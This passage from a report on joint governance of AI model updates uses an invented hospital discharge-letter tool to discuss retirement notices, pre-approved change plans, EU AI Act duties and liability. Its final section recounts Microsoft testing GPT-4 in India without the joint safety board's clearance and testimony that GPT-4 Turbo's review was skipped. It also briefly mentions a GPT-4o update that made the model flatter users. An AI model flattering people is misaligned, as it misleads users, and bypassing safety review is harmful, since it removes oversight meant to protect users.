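| OpenAI | 6 months for general models, 3 for specialised variants, as little as 2 weeks for previews | The policy sets notice periods, not a minimum life | Safety or compliance concerns |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Each active model has a tentative date before which it will not retire | Some partners' cloud platforms set their own dates |
| Microsoft | 60 days for general models, 30 for previews | Normally 18 months from launch for general models, with no extensions | Some suppliers' models last only 12 months, and security problems can bring an emergency retirement |
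| AWS | Stated for each model | Stated for each model, where applicable | Different rules cover models launched before 7 September 2026 |

For general models, OpenAI gives longer notice of retirement than the model contract's 90 days, while Anthropic gives only 60. Microsoft also notifies customers only 60 days ahead, but it sets the retirement date at launch, so customers who check can know the date 18 months ahead. Under AWS's older rules, a model stays available for at least six months after Amazon marks it as "Legacy".

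Developers may give less notice of a retirement than their policies state. In October 2026 OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would shut down versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although its stated minimum for general models is six. Its list of retirements doesn't explain the difference. Anthropic gave exactly 60 days' notice for Claude Opus 4.5, from 23 November 2026 to 22 January 2027. A hospital or its vendor shouldn't rely on getting more than the minimum, and a developer can change a published policy more easily than a signed contract.

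Microsoft lets customers of its standard services upgrade when a new default version appears, upgrade only when the old version retires, or never upgrade automatically. If a customer chooses never, its service stops on the retirement date. For a discharge tool, that may be the safest choice as long as someone remembers the date, because doctors can write letters from a template for a few days, while an automatic upgrade would put an untested model into use overnight. Microsoft recommends keeping an inventory of every model in use, with its version, upgrade setting, fallback and owner.

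Testing a replacement model in advance can be difficult too. Microsoft says customers can normally try one through its global service about 90 days before it retires the old model. But the replacement may not be available on a regional service until the upgrade happens. When Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o in March 2026, it moved standard regional customers to GPT-5.1, which had not previously been available on that kind of service in any region.

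### Why one customer can rarely block an update

Old model versions take up computing capacity that vendors want for new ones. Anthropic gives this as a reason for retiring models, and the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* also cites the cost and complexity of keeping old models publicly available. The number of versions grows quickly. A vendor that released one every month and promised each customer 12 months of pinning plus 90 days' notice could have 15 versions to run and secure at once. Anthropic listed 16 model names as active in early December 2026.

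Customers also want different things. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* points out that no single default could suit the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week. An update that introduces errors into one hospital's medication lists may fix another customer's billing codes, and the vendor has no obvious reason to let the first hospital decide for both.

A hospital can more realistically ask to delay the update for its own service, though the delay will normally end when the vendor retires the old version. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. That could suit a large hospital group partway through a long validation, but a small hospital probably couldn't afford it. As with any veto, the delay does little good unless hospitals use it to test the new version.

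### Approving a class of changes in advance

A committee that votes on every update will either delay updates or stop reading the documents submitted for them. The FDA faced a similar problem with AI medical devices, which manufacturers may want to retrain repeatedly, and addressed it with the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits this plan with its application to sell the device, and the FDA reviews the two together. Later changes that follow the plan need no new application.

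A plan has three parts:

1. **A description of modifications** lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make. It also states how often they will happen, whether software will make them automatically, and whether they will apply everywhere or only at certain sites.
2. **A modification protocol** explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It sets the pass marks in advance.
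3. **An impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes and explains how the manufacturer will limit the risks.

The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts. It is not legally binding and applies to medical devices, so a joint committee would be borrowing the method. A tool that only drafts letters, for example, may not be a medical device.

The FDA's hypothetical examples show how strictly a plan limits what the manufacturer can do. In one, software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided the software still detects instability as well as the original did, within a margin set in advance. A retrained version that meets those conditions can go straight into use. But if it can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer must submit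 a new application before advertising this, because the plan contains no test for predictions.

In another example, the manufacturer of software that recommends ventilator settings makes exactly the change its plan describes, but has to use a different standard for judging the right answer, so it needs a new application. If a change doesn't meet its acceptance criteria and the manufacturer can't trace the failure to something unrelated to the plan, it has to record the failure and leave the change out.

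The hospital committee could pre-approve changes to a letter's layout and wording in the same way. The vendor would release them without a meeting if the new version's overall accuracy was no more than one percentage point below that of the version the hospitals originally accepted, and its accuracy on medication lists no more than half a point below. Each limit would apply to the pessimistic end of the plausible range, which is roughly:

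**(f − e) / n − 1.96 × √(f + e − (f − e)² / n) / n**

Here f is the number of fixes, e is the number of new errors and n is the number of cases. The medication lists in the worked example had 3 fixes and 12 new errors in 1,000 cases, which gives a loss of about 1.7 points. The update fails, although it would easily pass on overall accuracy.

This rule also stops a vendor from passing by testing too little. Suppose a new version fixes 6 errors in medication lists and introduces 6 new ones across 1,000 cases. The measured net change is zero, but the true change could still be a loss of about 0.7 percentage points, so the version fails. With 24 fixes and 24 new errors across 4,000 cases, the worst plausible loss is about 0.3 points, so the version passes. The two-week trial beside the old version would supply enough letters for the larger test.

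The FDA's method would be weaker in a joint committee because the FDA is independent of the manufacturer, while the vendor has seats on the committee and would help write the tests for its own updates. The hospital members should therefore choose the test cases and keep them secret from the vendor. The committee should also keep the list of pre-approved changes short, as the FDA advises manufacturers to do, since a category such as "quality improvements" would cover almost anything.

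### Update rules for the hospital example

The invented charter left updates to Annex B, which might read:

| Item | Terms |
| --- | --- |
| Notice | The vendor gives notice of every change. For a major update, it does so at least 45 days before full release. |
| Automatic check | The vendor runs 500 stored cases after every change and sends the committee any difference in allergies, medicines or warning symptoms. |
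| Pre-approved changes | The vendor can release changes to layout and wording that pass the agreed limits, and reports the results at the next meeting. |
| Regression test | The hospitals test a major update on 1,000 of their own cases within 14 days of notice. |
| Trial | The new version runs beside the old one from day 15 to day 28. |
| Decision | The committee decides by day 30 and gives written reasons. |
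| Staged release | One hospital uses the new version from day 31, and all of them from day 45. |
| Watch period | Staff check at least 250 extra letters in the first week after full release. The period ends on day 75. |
| Rollback | The vendor keeps the old version ready until day 75 and can restore it within 24 hours. |
| Limit on delay | If the committee hasn't approved the update by day 90, the hospitals can accept it or leave the contract without penalty. |

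This timetable doesn't fit every supplier's policy. If the vendor rents its model from a company that gives 60 days' notice before retiring it, and starts the procedure on the day the notice arrives, the old model will become unavailable 15 days before the watch period ends. The vendor couldn't roll back after that. It can avoid this by starting the procedure when a suitable successor comes out, without waiting for the notice.

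## Who is responsible for what

Suppose the committee in the invented hospital group approves an update, and the new version leaves a penicillin allergy out of a discharge letter. The hospital doctor signs the letter without noticing, the family doctor prescribes penicillin, and the patient has a severe reaction. The question of who was responsible then has at least four answers.

The vendor's engineer made the filter adjustment that went wrong. The vendor's head of clinical products answers for that work, and so has to explain to the committee what happened and what will change. The hospital group is probably legally liable to the patient, because it treated the patient and sent the letter. The vendor may still have to pay part of the compensation if its contract promised accurate allergy lists.

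People often mean different things by "responsible". A vendor that calls a hospital responsible may mean only that a doctor signs every letter, while the hospital takes it to mean that it will have to pay. A committee's charter can prevent this misunderstanding by naming, for each task, who does it, who answers for it, who is liable and who pays.

The evidence on duties is fairly strong because it includes legislation and official standards. The rest is a model contract, legal commentary and one regulator's ruling about a hospital app. No source is a court judgment about a joint AI committee, so the conclusions about voting are arguments from general principles.

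### Why the committee itself owes nothing

A committee that exists only because of a contract is normally not a legal person. It can't own property, buy insurance or appear in court, so a patient can't sue it and a regulator can't fine it. Its decisions are legally the acts of the vendor and the deployer, whose people made them. The two could set up a joint company, which would be a legal person, but few would go to that trouble for one tool.

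Most members attend as employees, and employers are normally liable for their employees' negligence at work. A doctor may also have to answer to a professional regulator. The patient representative has less protection, because the hospital group pays them but may not employ them. The charter should guarantee cover for the representative's legal costs.

Every legal duty stays with the vendor or the deployer. The committee can decide who will run a test, but if the law requires a hospital to monitor a tool it uses and nobody does, the hospital has broken the law.

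### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The AI Act gives vendors and deployers separate duties for high-risk systems, but most of these don't apply yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as many medical devices. Lawmakers postponed the duties mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

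*Article 26*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk site, sets out the deployer's duties. A hospital with a high-risk system will have to follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It will also have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A person on duty who can stop the tool is better suited to that role than a committee that meets once a month.

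Two of these duties limit what a committee can decide. If the hospital has reason to think that the system may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend the system and tell the vendor and the authorities without undue delay. After a serious incident, the hospital must immediately tell the vendor first and then the authorities. If a charter required the vendor's consent to a suspension, the hospital could have to break either the charter or the law. The invented charter avoids this conflict by letting the hospital group suspend the system at any time.

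*Obligations of providers and deployers*, a repost of the Act's text, lists vendor duties that include a formal assessment before sale, registration, log-keeping and the correction of faults. Vendors will also have to report serious incidents to national authorities, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice about draft guidance on such reports. This reporting duty is not postponed, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are postponed, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027.

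Less is enforceable today. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* lists the bans on certain practices, the duties of companies that make general-purpose models, some transparency rules and AI literacy. Of these, literacy matters most to a hospital and its vendor. Both must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though the July 2026 amendments make clear that they needn't guarantee any particular level. Teaching doctors how the discharge tool typically fails would be a sensible measure.

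The discharge tool might not count as high-risk under the AI Act, even in an EU hospital, because it may be neither a medical device nor one of the Act's listed uses. The contract and ordinary negligence law would then matter far more than the Act.

### When a deployer becomes the provider

A deployer can take on the vendor's duties without intending to. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which will start to apply on the same dates, a deployer becomes the provider if it does any of the following:

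- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of some other system in a way that makes it high-risk.

The original vendor then stops being the provider of that system. It still has to help the new provider, and the amended text specifies that it must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. But it owes none of this if it clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A hospital group that began using the discharge tool to decide which emergency patients to treat first could find itself with a provider's duties and no help from the vendor.

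A vendor and deployer can't agree by contract that the deployer will never take on the provider's duties under Article 25 of the EU AI Act. Stephenson Harwood's *The roles of the provider and deployer in AI systems and models* (2024) advises that an organisation's role always depends on the facts. Article 25 has one exception, which lets a contract allocate the duties differently when a deployer has only put its name on the system.

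Under the AI Act, a modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's purpose. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, shows how hard this test is to apply. In one of his hypothetical cases, a retailer uses the vendor's settings page to change how a recruitment tool scores candidates, which may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same. A hospital that rewrites a tool's letter template could also face the question of whether its change is substantial.

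On Schnurr's reading, a third party becomes the provider when it makes the modification, so a vendor that replaces its own model remains the provider even if every hospital member of the committee voted for the change. It is less clear who the provider is if the hospital designs a change and the vendor only builds it. The committee's minutes should therefore record who proposed, built and switched on each change.

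An update can also end a vendor's exemption from new legal requirements. High-risk systems on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, in which case the provider must comply in full. A vendor might therefore resist a safer design in 2029 to avoid an expensive assessment, and hospital members should ask about this if a repair seems oddly slow.

Schnurr would leave routine updates outside the rules on substantial modification, a position that suits vendors. Companies including Microsoft and Apple gave support or input to the series he wrote the paper for, though he alone is responsible for its content. He also suggests that regulators consider checking periodically whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification. A committee that already compares each new version with the one the hospitals first accepted would have most of the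 evidence for that check.

### Paired standards in English hospitals, and a rule for banks

The English health service has a simpler arrangement, with one safety standard for each side. Under DCB0129, the manufacturer of a health IT system manages clinical risk, keeps safety documents and appoints a clinical safety officer. Under DCB0160, the organisation that uses the system manages the risks of introducing and running it. NHS guidance tells health organisations to check that the manufacturer complies with DCB0129, and not to adopt technology that doesn't meet the standards.

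According to NHS Digital's *Guidance on Clinical Safety requirements*, DCB0160 covers modified systems as well as new ones, so both the hospital and the vendor should reassess the risks after a major update. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* explains that any health organisation considering a product can ask for the manufacturer's safety documents and should receive them. A joint committee would be a good place for the hospital's and vendor's safety officers to compare their assessments.

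The standards have less legal force than their wording suggests. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health bodies need only "have regard to" the current versions, which date from 2018, although NHS Digital's guidance calls compliance mandatory. Newer legislation allows a stricter duty to comply, and since February 2026 that duty can extend to IT suppliers. Future versions will probably use these powers.

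The two standards also fit AI poorly. NHS England held 11 focus groups in 2025, and all of them found important gaps, including in AI governance and collaboration between organisations. A consultation on revising both standards closed in September 2026. Until new versions appear, a hospital that wants its AI vendor to have firm duties should put them in the contract.

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, a bank that buys technology services from an outside supplier remains fully responsible for meeting its own legal obligations. It can give an AI vendor seats on an oversight committee, but it can't shift that responsibility to the committee. The bank must also plan how it would leave a supplier that supports a critical function.

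| Duty | Who has it | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support staff's understanding of AI | Vendor and deployer | In force in the EU |
| Monitor a high-risk system, assign competent people to oversee it and suspend it if it may be dangerous | Deployer | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Assess a high-risk system before sale and correct its faults | Vendor | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
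| Report serious incidents with a high-risk system to the authorities | Vendor | Formally applies, but probably has little effect until the definition of high-risk does |
| Have regard to the clinical safety standards | Health bodies | In force in England, with stricter versions likely |
| Remain responsible for services from outside technology suppliers | Banks | In force in the EU |

### How a contract moves the cost

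A vendor and a deployer can agree by contract which of them ends up paying, but their contract can't remove a patient's rights, because the patient never signed it. In English law, for example, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 prevents a business from excluding its liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, though two businesses can still generally agree that one will reimburse the other.

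Even the customer-friendly opening terms of the model contract by Bridge and colleagues leave much of the risk with the customer. The customer is responsible for how it uses the outputs, and the vendor is liable for the consequences only to the extent that its own breach of the agreement, such as a missed accuracy target, caused them. The customer must also cover the vendor's losses when people who receive the outputs use them, except to the extent that the vendor's breach caused those losses. In the hospital group's case, those people would include family doctors who prescribe based on the letters.

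The opening terms also forbid customers to use the AI to operate services "responsible for the immediate health or safety of individuals" without the vendor's written permission. A vendor could argue that hospital care is such a service, so the hospital group should get written permission before it sends the first letter. Otherwise, it risks having to cover the vendor's losses from a breach.

Some vendors will insist on taking less responsibility. For those negotiations, Bridge and colleagues offer fallback wording that lets the vendor change the service at any time and makes it not responsible for the customer's reliance on the outputs. They warn that this wording arguably removes the vendor's accountability even when the vendor breaks an express promise. A matching fallback makes the customer cover third-party claims arising from its use of the service.

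In a hypothetical settlement, the hospital group pays the patient with the penicillin allergy £400,000. An arbitrator attributes 60% of the loss to the faulty filter and 40% to the doctor's failure to notice.

| Contract | Vendor pays | Hospital group pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening terms, with an accuracy target for allergy lists that the vendor missed | £240,000 | £160,000 |
| The same, but with a £100,000 cap on the vendor's liability | £100,000 | £300,000 |
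| Opening terms, with only an overall accuracy target, which the vendor met | £0 | £400,000 |
| Vendor-friendly fallback | Probably £0 | Probably £400,000 |

The third contract has the same liability clause as the first and, if the vendor broke no other promise, the same result as the fallback. A hospital that wins on liability but forgets to require accurate allergy lists may gain very little, so the specific targets are worth at least as much of its lawyers' time.

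Even a good liability clause protects a hospital only up to the amount the vendor can pay, so a hospital should ask a small vendor about its insurance. Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* warns buyers against long contracts that mainly push risk onto the other side, and that no contract is a failsafe. A vendor that fears ruinous claims also has a reason to report fewer problems.

### Does a vote for an update add liability?

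A hospital group's lawyers might advise against joining a committee that approves updates, because voting for an update makes the hospitals partly responsible for the choice. If the hospitals only receive notice of a change, they can say that the vendor chose it.

The lawyers would have three good points. First, the test in the earlier worked decision showed 12 new errors in medication lists. Once the hospital members had read that result, the group could hardly claim that a medication error was unforeseeable, and foreseeability is central to negligence. Second, the hospitals had control over the change, since they could have said no. Third, the vendor might argue that a customer who approved a change gave up the right under the contract to complain about it.

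The hospital group owed its patients reasonable care before it joined any committee. A hospital that had the chance to test an update and chose not to could seem more careless than one that tested it and made a difficult decision. If the group uses a high-risk system in the EU, it will also have to monitor that system and sometimes suspend it, regardless of who approved the latest version. Refusing an update isn't automatically the safe choice either, since the old version in the worked example produced more faulty drafts overall.

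These arguments depend on whether the vote creates a new duty or only provides evidence about an existing one. For harm to patients, it mostly provides evidence. Minutes that record the 12 new errors, the reasons for accepting them and a pharmacist's check on every medication list would help the hospital group show reasonable care. If the minutes instead record the same errors and a vote in favour without discussion, the group would be worse off than if it had no minutes.

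Committee approval could weaken the vendor's contractual promises, but one sentence in the charter can remove most of that danger by stating that approval does not release the vendor from any promise about accuracy, testing or notice. The charter should also state that the vendor may not rely on an approval if it withheld relevant results. A vendor could fairly ask for an exception where it disclosed a specific fault and the hospitals accepted that fault in writing.

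The vendor also takes on some risk by joining the committee. If the hospitals' monthly papers show that the tool keeps omitting allergies, the vendor can no longer say it didn't know. Its lawyers might prefer not to receive those papers, which is another reason for the contract to require the exchange of information.

### The Royal Free and DeepMind

In a well-known British case, a regulator divided responsibility between the Royal Free London, a group of public hospitals, and the technology company DeepMind. The two had worked together on Streams, an app that alerts doctors and nurses when test results suggest an acute kidney injury.

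DeepMind received the records of 1.6 million patients to test and develop the app. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data protection law, found that the hospital trust had broken the law by handing them over. Kwon, in *Google's DeepMind, UK's NHS Criticized for Sharing Data*, reports that the regulator thought patients would not have reasonably expected this use of their data and that the trust should have been far more open with them. The regulator did not find that DeepMind had broken the law.

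Under the Data Protection Act 1998, the legal duties fell on the organisation that decided why and how to use the data. That was the trust, and DeepMind acted on its behalf. The trust alone held these duties, even though DeepMind was a large company with deep technical expertise, worked closely with the trust, and had appointed an independent review panel.

The Royal Free London trust promised the regulator to commission an outside audit, which the law firm Linklaters completed in 2018. Linklaters concluded that the trust's use of Streams at the time was lawful and that DeepMind used patient information only to provide the app, under the trust's direction. The trust later reported that by July 2019 the regulator had no outstanding concerns about how the app handled personal data.

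The audit also found that Streams did not use AI. It applied a simple decision tree, a fixed series of yes-or-no steps that hospitals across the NHS already used. The case is therefore evidence about responsibility for data, but it doesn't show who would be responsible for a model whose behaviour changes after an update.

One recommendation from the legal audit of Royal Free London's use of Streams is still useful for AI contracts. King (2018), in *Royal Free London publishes findings of legal audit in use of Streams*, reports that the auditors wanted DeepMind to have an express duty to tell the trust if it thought the trust's instructions broke data protection law. DeepMind agreed to work with the trust on adding this duty. Without it, a vendor could follow an unlawful instruction without voicing its doubts, leaving the deployer to face the regulator.

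A joint committee's charter should extend this duty to both sides, and to safety as well as law. The hospital group would have to speak up if it thought a vendor's release was unsafe, and the vendor if it thought the hospitals were using the tool unsafely. The auditors also recommended that the trust end an old memorandum about services it had planned with DeepMind, because it was no longer relevant. A committee should end outdated documents like that at its annual review, before somebody relies on one.

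### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described a wider difficulty in 1980, in an article on the moral responsibility of public officials. When many people contribute to a decision, it can be hard even in principle to say which of them is to blame for the result. He called this the problem of many hands. Applied to a joint committee, the argument runs as follows:

1. It is fair to blame people for a harm only if they could have known about it and could have prevented it.
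2. A joint committee divides knowledge and control among many people. With the faulty filter, the engineer knew about the change and only the doctors saw the letters.
3. So perhaps nobody had both enough knowledge and enough control.
4. Each member can also point to the vote and say that the others agreed.

A joint committee may make a serious mistake for which nobody seems responsible. Sharing the work can make such a mistake more likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that an engineer, an analyst and a doctor each independently catch 60% of serious faults. Together they catch about 94%. If each relaxes because the other two are also checking, and catches only 25%, together they catch about 58%, slightly fewer than one careful person would catch alone.

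The usual way to settle responsibility is to assign duties in advance. With a medical AI system, for example, the engineer has to announce every change to a filter, the analyst has to look for patterns in the doctors' corrections, and the doctor has to compare the allergy list with the patient's record. After an accident, the committee can then check whether each person did what they had agreed to do, instead of working out who caused the whole outcome, which is much harder.

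Giving each company a list of duties works well for faults that somebody foresaw, but Schnurr describes a hypothetical hospital where it would not be enough. One company's software estimates the risk of each operation, and another company's ward alarm uses that estimate to set its sensitivity. The first company releases a planned update that makes its estimates more accurate. The alarm then starts to perform worse, even though nobody has touched it and both companies may have carried out every duty on their lists.

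Somebody therefore has to be responsible for how the systems work together, and the hospital is the best candidate because it connected them and may be the only party that can see them all. But it can do the job only if each vendor announces changes to its system. Schnurr finds that the AI Act contains few rules on how companies should notify each other of modifications, so a contract has to require these notices.

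Named duties can also produce a scapegoat. If the charter makes the analyst responsible for spotting patterns but the hospital group gives that person no time and no access to the logs, the charter only determines in advance who will be blamed. Anyone with a named duty should have the power and resources to carry it out, and a right to tell the committee when they don't. With that condition, the reply largely succeeds. Some accidents will still happen when everybody has done their job, and the contract should specify who pays for those without requiring anyone to be at fault.

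### A responsibility table for the hospital example

This hypothetical table assumes the opening terms of the model contract, including specific accuracy targets and the provision that approval does not release the vendor from its promises. One senior person on each side is responsible for most of that side's work, so that patients and regulators know whom to ask. The liability entries are only likely outcomes, since a court would consider the facts of each case.

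| Task | Who does it | Who answers for it | Who is probably liable to an injured patient | Who pays under the contract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Announce every change | The vendor's engineer | The vendor's head of clinical products | The hospital group, and possibly the vendor | The vendor, for loss that its silence caused |
| Test the complete release | The vendor's clinical safety lead | The vendor's head of clinical products | The hospital group, and possibly the vendor | The vendor, if it skipped a promised test or hid a result |
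| Test the update on the hospitals' own cases | The hospital group's analyst and doctors | The medical director | The hospital group | The hospital group |
| Approve a major update | The members from both sides | The medical director and the head of clinical products, each for their own side's vote | Either organisation, if it was careless | The vendor for loss from its own breach, and the hospital group for the rest |
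| Check and sign a letter | The hospital doctor | The medical director | The hospital group | The hospital group, less any share that the vendor's breach caused |
| Check the effect on other software | The hospital group's named manager | The medical director | The hospital group | The hospital group, unless the vendor failed to announce the change |
| Stop the tool in an emergency | The person on duty on either side | That side's senior member | Either organisation, if it had good reason to stop the tool and didn't | The organisation that should have stopped it |
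| Report a serious incident | The two named managers | The medical director and the head of clinical products | Either organisation, if its delay caused further harm | The organisation that reported late |
| Warn that an instruction looks unlawful or unsafe | Any member who notices | That side's senior member | The organisation that gave the instruction, and possibly the one that kept quiet | Each organisation, for the loss that its own breach caused |

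## The Microsoft–OpenAI Deployment Safety Board

The Deployment Safety Board is a joint body that Microsoft and OpenAI set up to review powerful AI models before release. OpenAI, the vendor, develops the models. Microsoft is the deployer because it puts them into products such as its search engine, Bing. Microsoft also supplies the models to its own customers through its cloud service, Azure, and has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI.

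The main evidence for how the board works is Microsoft's own description. Evidence of how people acted when the board was inconvenient comes from journalists' accounts of disputes inside OpenAI and from testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit that went to trial in 2026. The witnesses testified under oath, but some had left OpenAI unhappy with how Sam Altman, its chief executive, ran the company.

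### How the review is meant to work

Microsoft (2023) described the board in *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*, a statement for the British government's AI Safety Summit. The companies established the board's processes in 2021, expecting to need a thorough safety review well before any law required one. The review has four steps:

1. **A threshold.** The companies have agreed on levels of capability that trigger a review. A model that reaches one needs a review before its first release or "downstream deployment", which presumably means its use in further products.
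2. **Written evidence.** Teams from both companies record how they identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. Where appropriate, this includes adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave, and evaluations by outsiders.
3. **The joint review.** The board considers the evidence. Part of its task is to find out what the model can do.
4. **Microsoft's own review.** Microsoft then assesses the model inside the finished product, where it can add safeguards and measure whether they work.

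By October 2023 the companies had used this process on several models, including GPT-4.

The fourth step matters because the same model can be safe in one product and dangerous in another, and the safeguards a product needs may not be obvious from the model alone. A public chatbot might need a filter against instructions for making weapons, while a tool that drafts discharge letters needs a check on medicines.

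Microsoft's short description of the board omits most of what a charter would contain. It doesn't specify the thresholds, the members, how disagreements are settled, or the penalty for releasing a model without review. It also doesn't specify who decides whether a model has reached a threshold, which turned out to be important.

The board only partly meets the tests for a joint committee. It belongs to both companies, and later accounts describe it as approving or not approving releases, which implies a decision right. But it mainly reviews models before release, and Microsoft doesn't describe it as monitoring them in use.

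### New models for a service already running

The board's design is useful beyond first launches because a review before release can also be a review of an update. Bing had been running for more than a decade when Microsoft began adding GPT-4 to it, so for Bing's users the new model was a major update to an existing service. A hospital is in much the same position when its vendor replaces the model behind a discharge tool.

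One good feature is that both companies have to write down their evidence before the decision. Another is that approving the model doesn't count as approving the product. In the invented hospital group, the hospitals would still test a new model on their own letters, even if the vendor had shown the committee that it was generally sound.

The capability thresholds are less suitable. They make sense for catching a model that suddenly becomes able to do something dangerous, but a change can harm users without making the model more capable. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 made the model flatter people, and a one-line instruction could make a discharge tool leave out warning symptoms. A review that starts only when a model becomes more capable would probably miss both.

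Microsoft has other procedures for changes of that kind. After it released Bing Chat, a chatbot built partly on GPT-4, its testers kept attacking the product, and it updated its automated measurements whenever the product changed. It also released the chatbot in stages and limited the length of conversations, since long ones tended to drift. The statement presents these as Microsoft's own measures, so the continuing oversight that a joint committee would share seems to have stayed largely with the deployer.

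### The India test

In late 2022 Microsoft, the deployer, tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the joint board's clearance, months before the model's public release. This is the clearest known case of someone bypassing the board.

The fullest account comes from Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter who wrote a book about OpenAI. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from the book, the trouble began in the winter of 2022, when Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

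Around the same time, Microsoft ran the Indian test. Altman did not tell the directors that it had gone ahead without approval. In Hagey's account, they found out when an OpenAI employee stopped one of them in the hallway after a six-hour board meeting in which neither Altman nor Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had mentioned the test.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a similar allegation in the *New York Times* in June 2024. He said he had been told that Microsoft hadn't obtained approval, and that the safety board did nothing to stop a wider release once it learned of the test. Microsoft first replied that the test had not used any OpenAI model. It later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. Kokotajlo's claim that the board then failed to act is second-hand, and Microsoft's confirmation doesn't establish whether it is true.

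Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, said at the 2026 trial that she thought the model in India posed no great risk but that the precedent mattered.

In Microsoft's defense, a small test is a standard way to limit harm, and the company lists gradual release among its safeguards for Bing Chat. If the test reached few people and the model was fairly harmless, a full review might have added little.

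But gradual release is a sensible second step, after somebody has reviewed the model. If it replaces the review, the first users discover the faults. Somebody also has to judge whether a test is small and the model harmless, and in India the company that wanted to run the test made that judgement. The company could use the same reasoning to excuse the next test, which might involve a more dangerous model. Campbell's two points are therefore compatible, and a charter could meet both with a quick procedure for small trials, as long as the committee hears about every trial before it starts.

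### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

The second episode concerns GPT-4 Turbo, an upgraded version of GPT-4. OpenAI announced it in November 2023, less than two weeks after Microsoft had cited the joint board in its statement to the British government as evidence of responsible practice.

In recorded testimony that the jury saw on 6 May 2026, Mira Murati described a conversation she had with Altman, while she was OpenAI's chief technology officer, about whether a new model needed a safety review. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared the model to skip it. When a lawyer asked Murati whether she believed that Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no."

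The allegation predates the trial. Windows Central, drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporting, describes a screenshot, purportedly from Murati's Slack messages, in which Altman indicated that the legal team saw no need for the joint safety board to review GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI's lead counsel contradicted this. The screenshot makes it less likely that Murati's memory had changed by 2026, but it apparently also came from her, so it isn't fully independent of her testimony.

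Murati now runs her own AI company, so she may have a motive to criticise a competitor. But Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023 and pressed the directors to justify removing him. She complained more broadly that he told different people opposite things.

Altman's reported answers were general and did not address what he told Murati about GPT-4 Turbo. Gold, Delouya and Eadicicco report in *'Are you completely trustworthy?'* that he spoke of "misunderstandings", said he had not been trying to deceive OpenAI's directors, and was unaware of some of the accusations against him. He also called himself honest and trustworthy, according to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026).

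Accounts conflict on whether the model was released without a review. Steven Molo, Elon Musk's lawyer, contended that it was, but summaries of Murati's deposition indicate that she had it reviewed anyway. If that is right, the review happened because she checked the chief executive's claim with the lawyers, and a less senior employee might have taken his word for it.

The local news site Piedmont Exedra reports that Molo put his version of events to David Schizer, an expert on non-profit organisations whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour. Schizer said that a board of directors could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer assumed that Molo's facts were true, so it isn't evidence that they were. The principle is still a good one for a joint committee, because people who skip a review can't know beforehand that the model is safe.

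The disagreement also shows why a charter needs to define "major update" clearly. GPT-4 Turbo was a new version of a model the board had already reviewed, so someone could have argued in good faith that it needed no second review. If the companies had agreed that every new version needed review, or had named someone to decide, Murati wouldn't have had to work out what the lawyers had said.

### Which board each account means

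Reports of these events use the word "board" for several different bodies, and some describe the safety board as OpenAI's own. OpenAI's board of directors, which dismissed Altman in November 2023, oversees the company and did not carry out the safety reviews. Microsoft also has an internal committee called the Responsible AI Council, led by two of its senior executives.

| Episode | What the accounts call the reviewing body | Which body it probably was |
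| --- | --- | --- |
| Three enhancements to GPT-4 | OpenAI's "joint safety committee with Microsoft" | The joint Deployment Safety Board |
| Test in India | The same committee | The joint Deployment Safety Board |
| GPT-4 Turbo | "Joint safety board" in Windows Central, "internal safety board" in Harrison Dupré's article | Almost certainly the joint Deployment Safety Board |

Only the last of these is in doubt. In both descriptions, Altman told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers had approved skipping a safety review, so they almost certainly refer to the same exchange. The earlier one specifically names the joint board with Microsoft, and "internal" could mean that the board was not open to outsiders. OpenAI had therefore probably made the promise to Microsoft as well, although "internal", taken literally, suggests that OpenAI broke only its own rule.

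### What the court decided

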